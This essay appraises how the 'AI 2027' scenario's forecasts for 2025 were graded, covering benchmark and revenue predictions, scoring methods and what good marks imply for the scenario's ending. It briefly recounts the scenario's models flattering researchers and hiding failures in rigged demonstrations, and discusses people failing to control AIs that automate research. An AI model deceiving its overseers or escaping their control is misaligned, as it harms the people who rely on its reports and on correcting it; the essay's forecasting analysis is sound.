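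Other descriptions were specific enough to turn out wrong. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the real gap between the leading American companies was two months at most. The AI Futures Project also conceded in August that "China Wakes Up", the mid-2026 part of the story, seems not to have happened.

The writers graded their own predictions, and fairly strictly. They published their misses and led with a figure of about 65 per cent when another way of averaging would have given 75 or 84. But even a strict author has a lot of discretion when grading their own work. Their biggest error was to expect the public to pay much more attention to AI, and they responded partly by wondering whether they had picked the wrong survey. They may well have, but their explanation would be more convincing if they had also questioned the measures on which they did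 well.

Revising the estimate of where a scenario started can also change the mark a prediction gets. The writers published before METR reported an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. They then decided that AI had been helping researchers less at the start of the scenario than they had thought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had believed AI made research 1.2 times as fast and would make it 1.4 times as fast a year later, but now think the true figures were 1.05 and 1.2. The speed-up grew by 0.15, three quarters of the 0.2 they predicted, but measured from their original estimate of 1.2, it didn't grow at all. When a critic on the blog Second Thoughts questioned the very low mark for this quantity, one of the writers replied that the mark was low mostly because of this sort of revision rather than slow growth.

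A scenario's grade also means little without other forecasts to compare it with. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which the AI Futures Project helped to write, analyses a survey of forecasts for the same year. The respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by December, which was too high, as was the forecast in *AI 2027*. They also predicted only about half of the leading companies' combined revenue, while *AI 2027* was close on OpenAI's.

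### What good marks say about the ending

Some of AI 2027's claims about alignment can be graded. In late 2025, the scenario's models flatter researchers and hide their failures in rigged demonstrations, but they no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless a user provokes them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checked the claim about incidents and listed Grok's MechaHitler episode as a possible counterexample. A reader commented that benchmarks and revenue get rigorous marks while the claims about alignment get none, and argued that nobody can grade the statement that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. That is a little too strong for the late-2025 claims, but those concern models that people can still correct, and the scenario's ending is about models they can't.

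Good early marks should still raise a reader's estimate of the ending somewhat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ending requires AIs to automate AI research within a few years and people to fail to control those AIs. A reader gives the first a 30 per cent chance, and the second a 10 per cent chance if the first happens, so the ending has a 3 per cent chance. If the marks lead the reader to double the first figure to 60 per cent and keep the second, the chance of the ending rises to 6 per cent. Even certainty about the first would raise it only to 10 per cent. A reader who started with 80 per cent for the second figure would go from 24 to 48 per cent on the same evidence.

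So two people can agree about every mark and still disagree widely about how likely extinction is. To settle that, they would need evidence about the second figure, such as staged tests or the incident at Hugging Face. The two figures are partly linked, because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix faults, so good marks for speed also give some reason to worry about control.

A good record may also earn forecasters some trust on other subjects. According to the scenario's website, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo got many things wrong but anticipated $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports more than a year before ChatGPT. Those predictions about technology and policy are impressive, but predicting what goals a superintelligent system will have is a different task, and nobody has yet had a chance to build a record at it.

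If events come later than a scenario predicted, that does little to refute its ending. When the group lengthened its forecasts at the end of 2025, The Independent reported the change as a revision to a "doom timeline". The change was about how quickly AI would improve, not about whether anyone could control it, so the disaster could still come, for example in 2034 instead of 2030. The same article quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". That is too harsh on the revenue forecast, which was nearly right. A critic who wants to apply his description to the ending has to dispute the premises about goals and control.

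### Whether the story added any evidence

Most of the grades given in February would have been the same if Kokotajlo and colleagues had published a spreadsheet instead of a story. They based the scenario on extrapolated trends, war games and expert advice, and whatever evidence there is for it comes from those. They say Scott Alexander joined to rewrite the material "in an engaging style". His prose didn't make the events any more likely, though narrative detail tends to make them seem so.

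The story did add claims about how events lead to one another, which a list of separate numbers would have left out. In the story, companies concentrate on coding first, better coding speeds up research, and faster research produces the next model. The writers consider the part set in early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very close to what happened. Readers can check the order of events as well as the dates. If AI had transformed medicine first while programmers carried on as before, that would have counted against the story's order. Lifland defends detail in a similar way in the AXRP interview. He thinks working through a specific hypothesis is useful even if that hypothesis is unlikely.

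Many readers took the year in the title AI 2027 as the date its writers expected, because people remember a year more easily than a range of dates. When Kokotajlo gave a later date, he therefore seemed to have changed his forecast. He had changed it somewhat, but he already expected a date later than 2027 when the story came out. A writer who wants both a memorable story and a fair grade could print the median and the range on the first page, next to the title.
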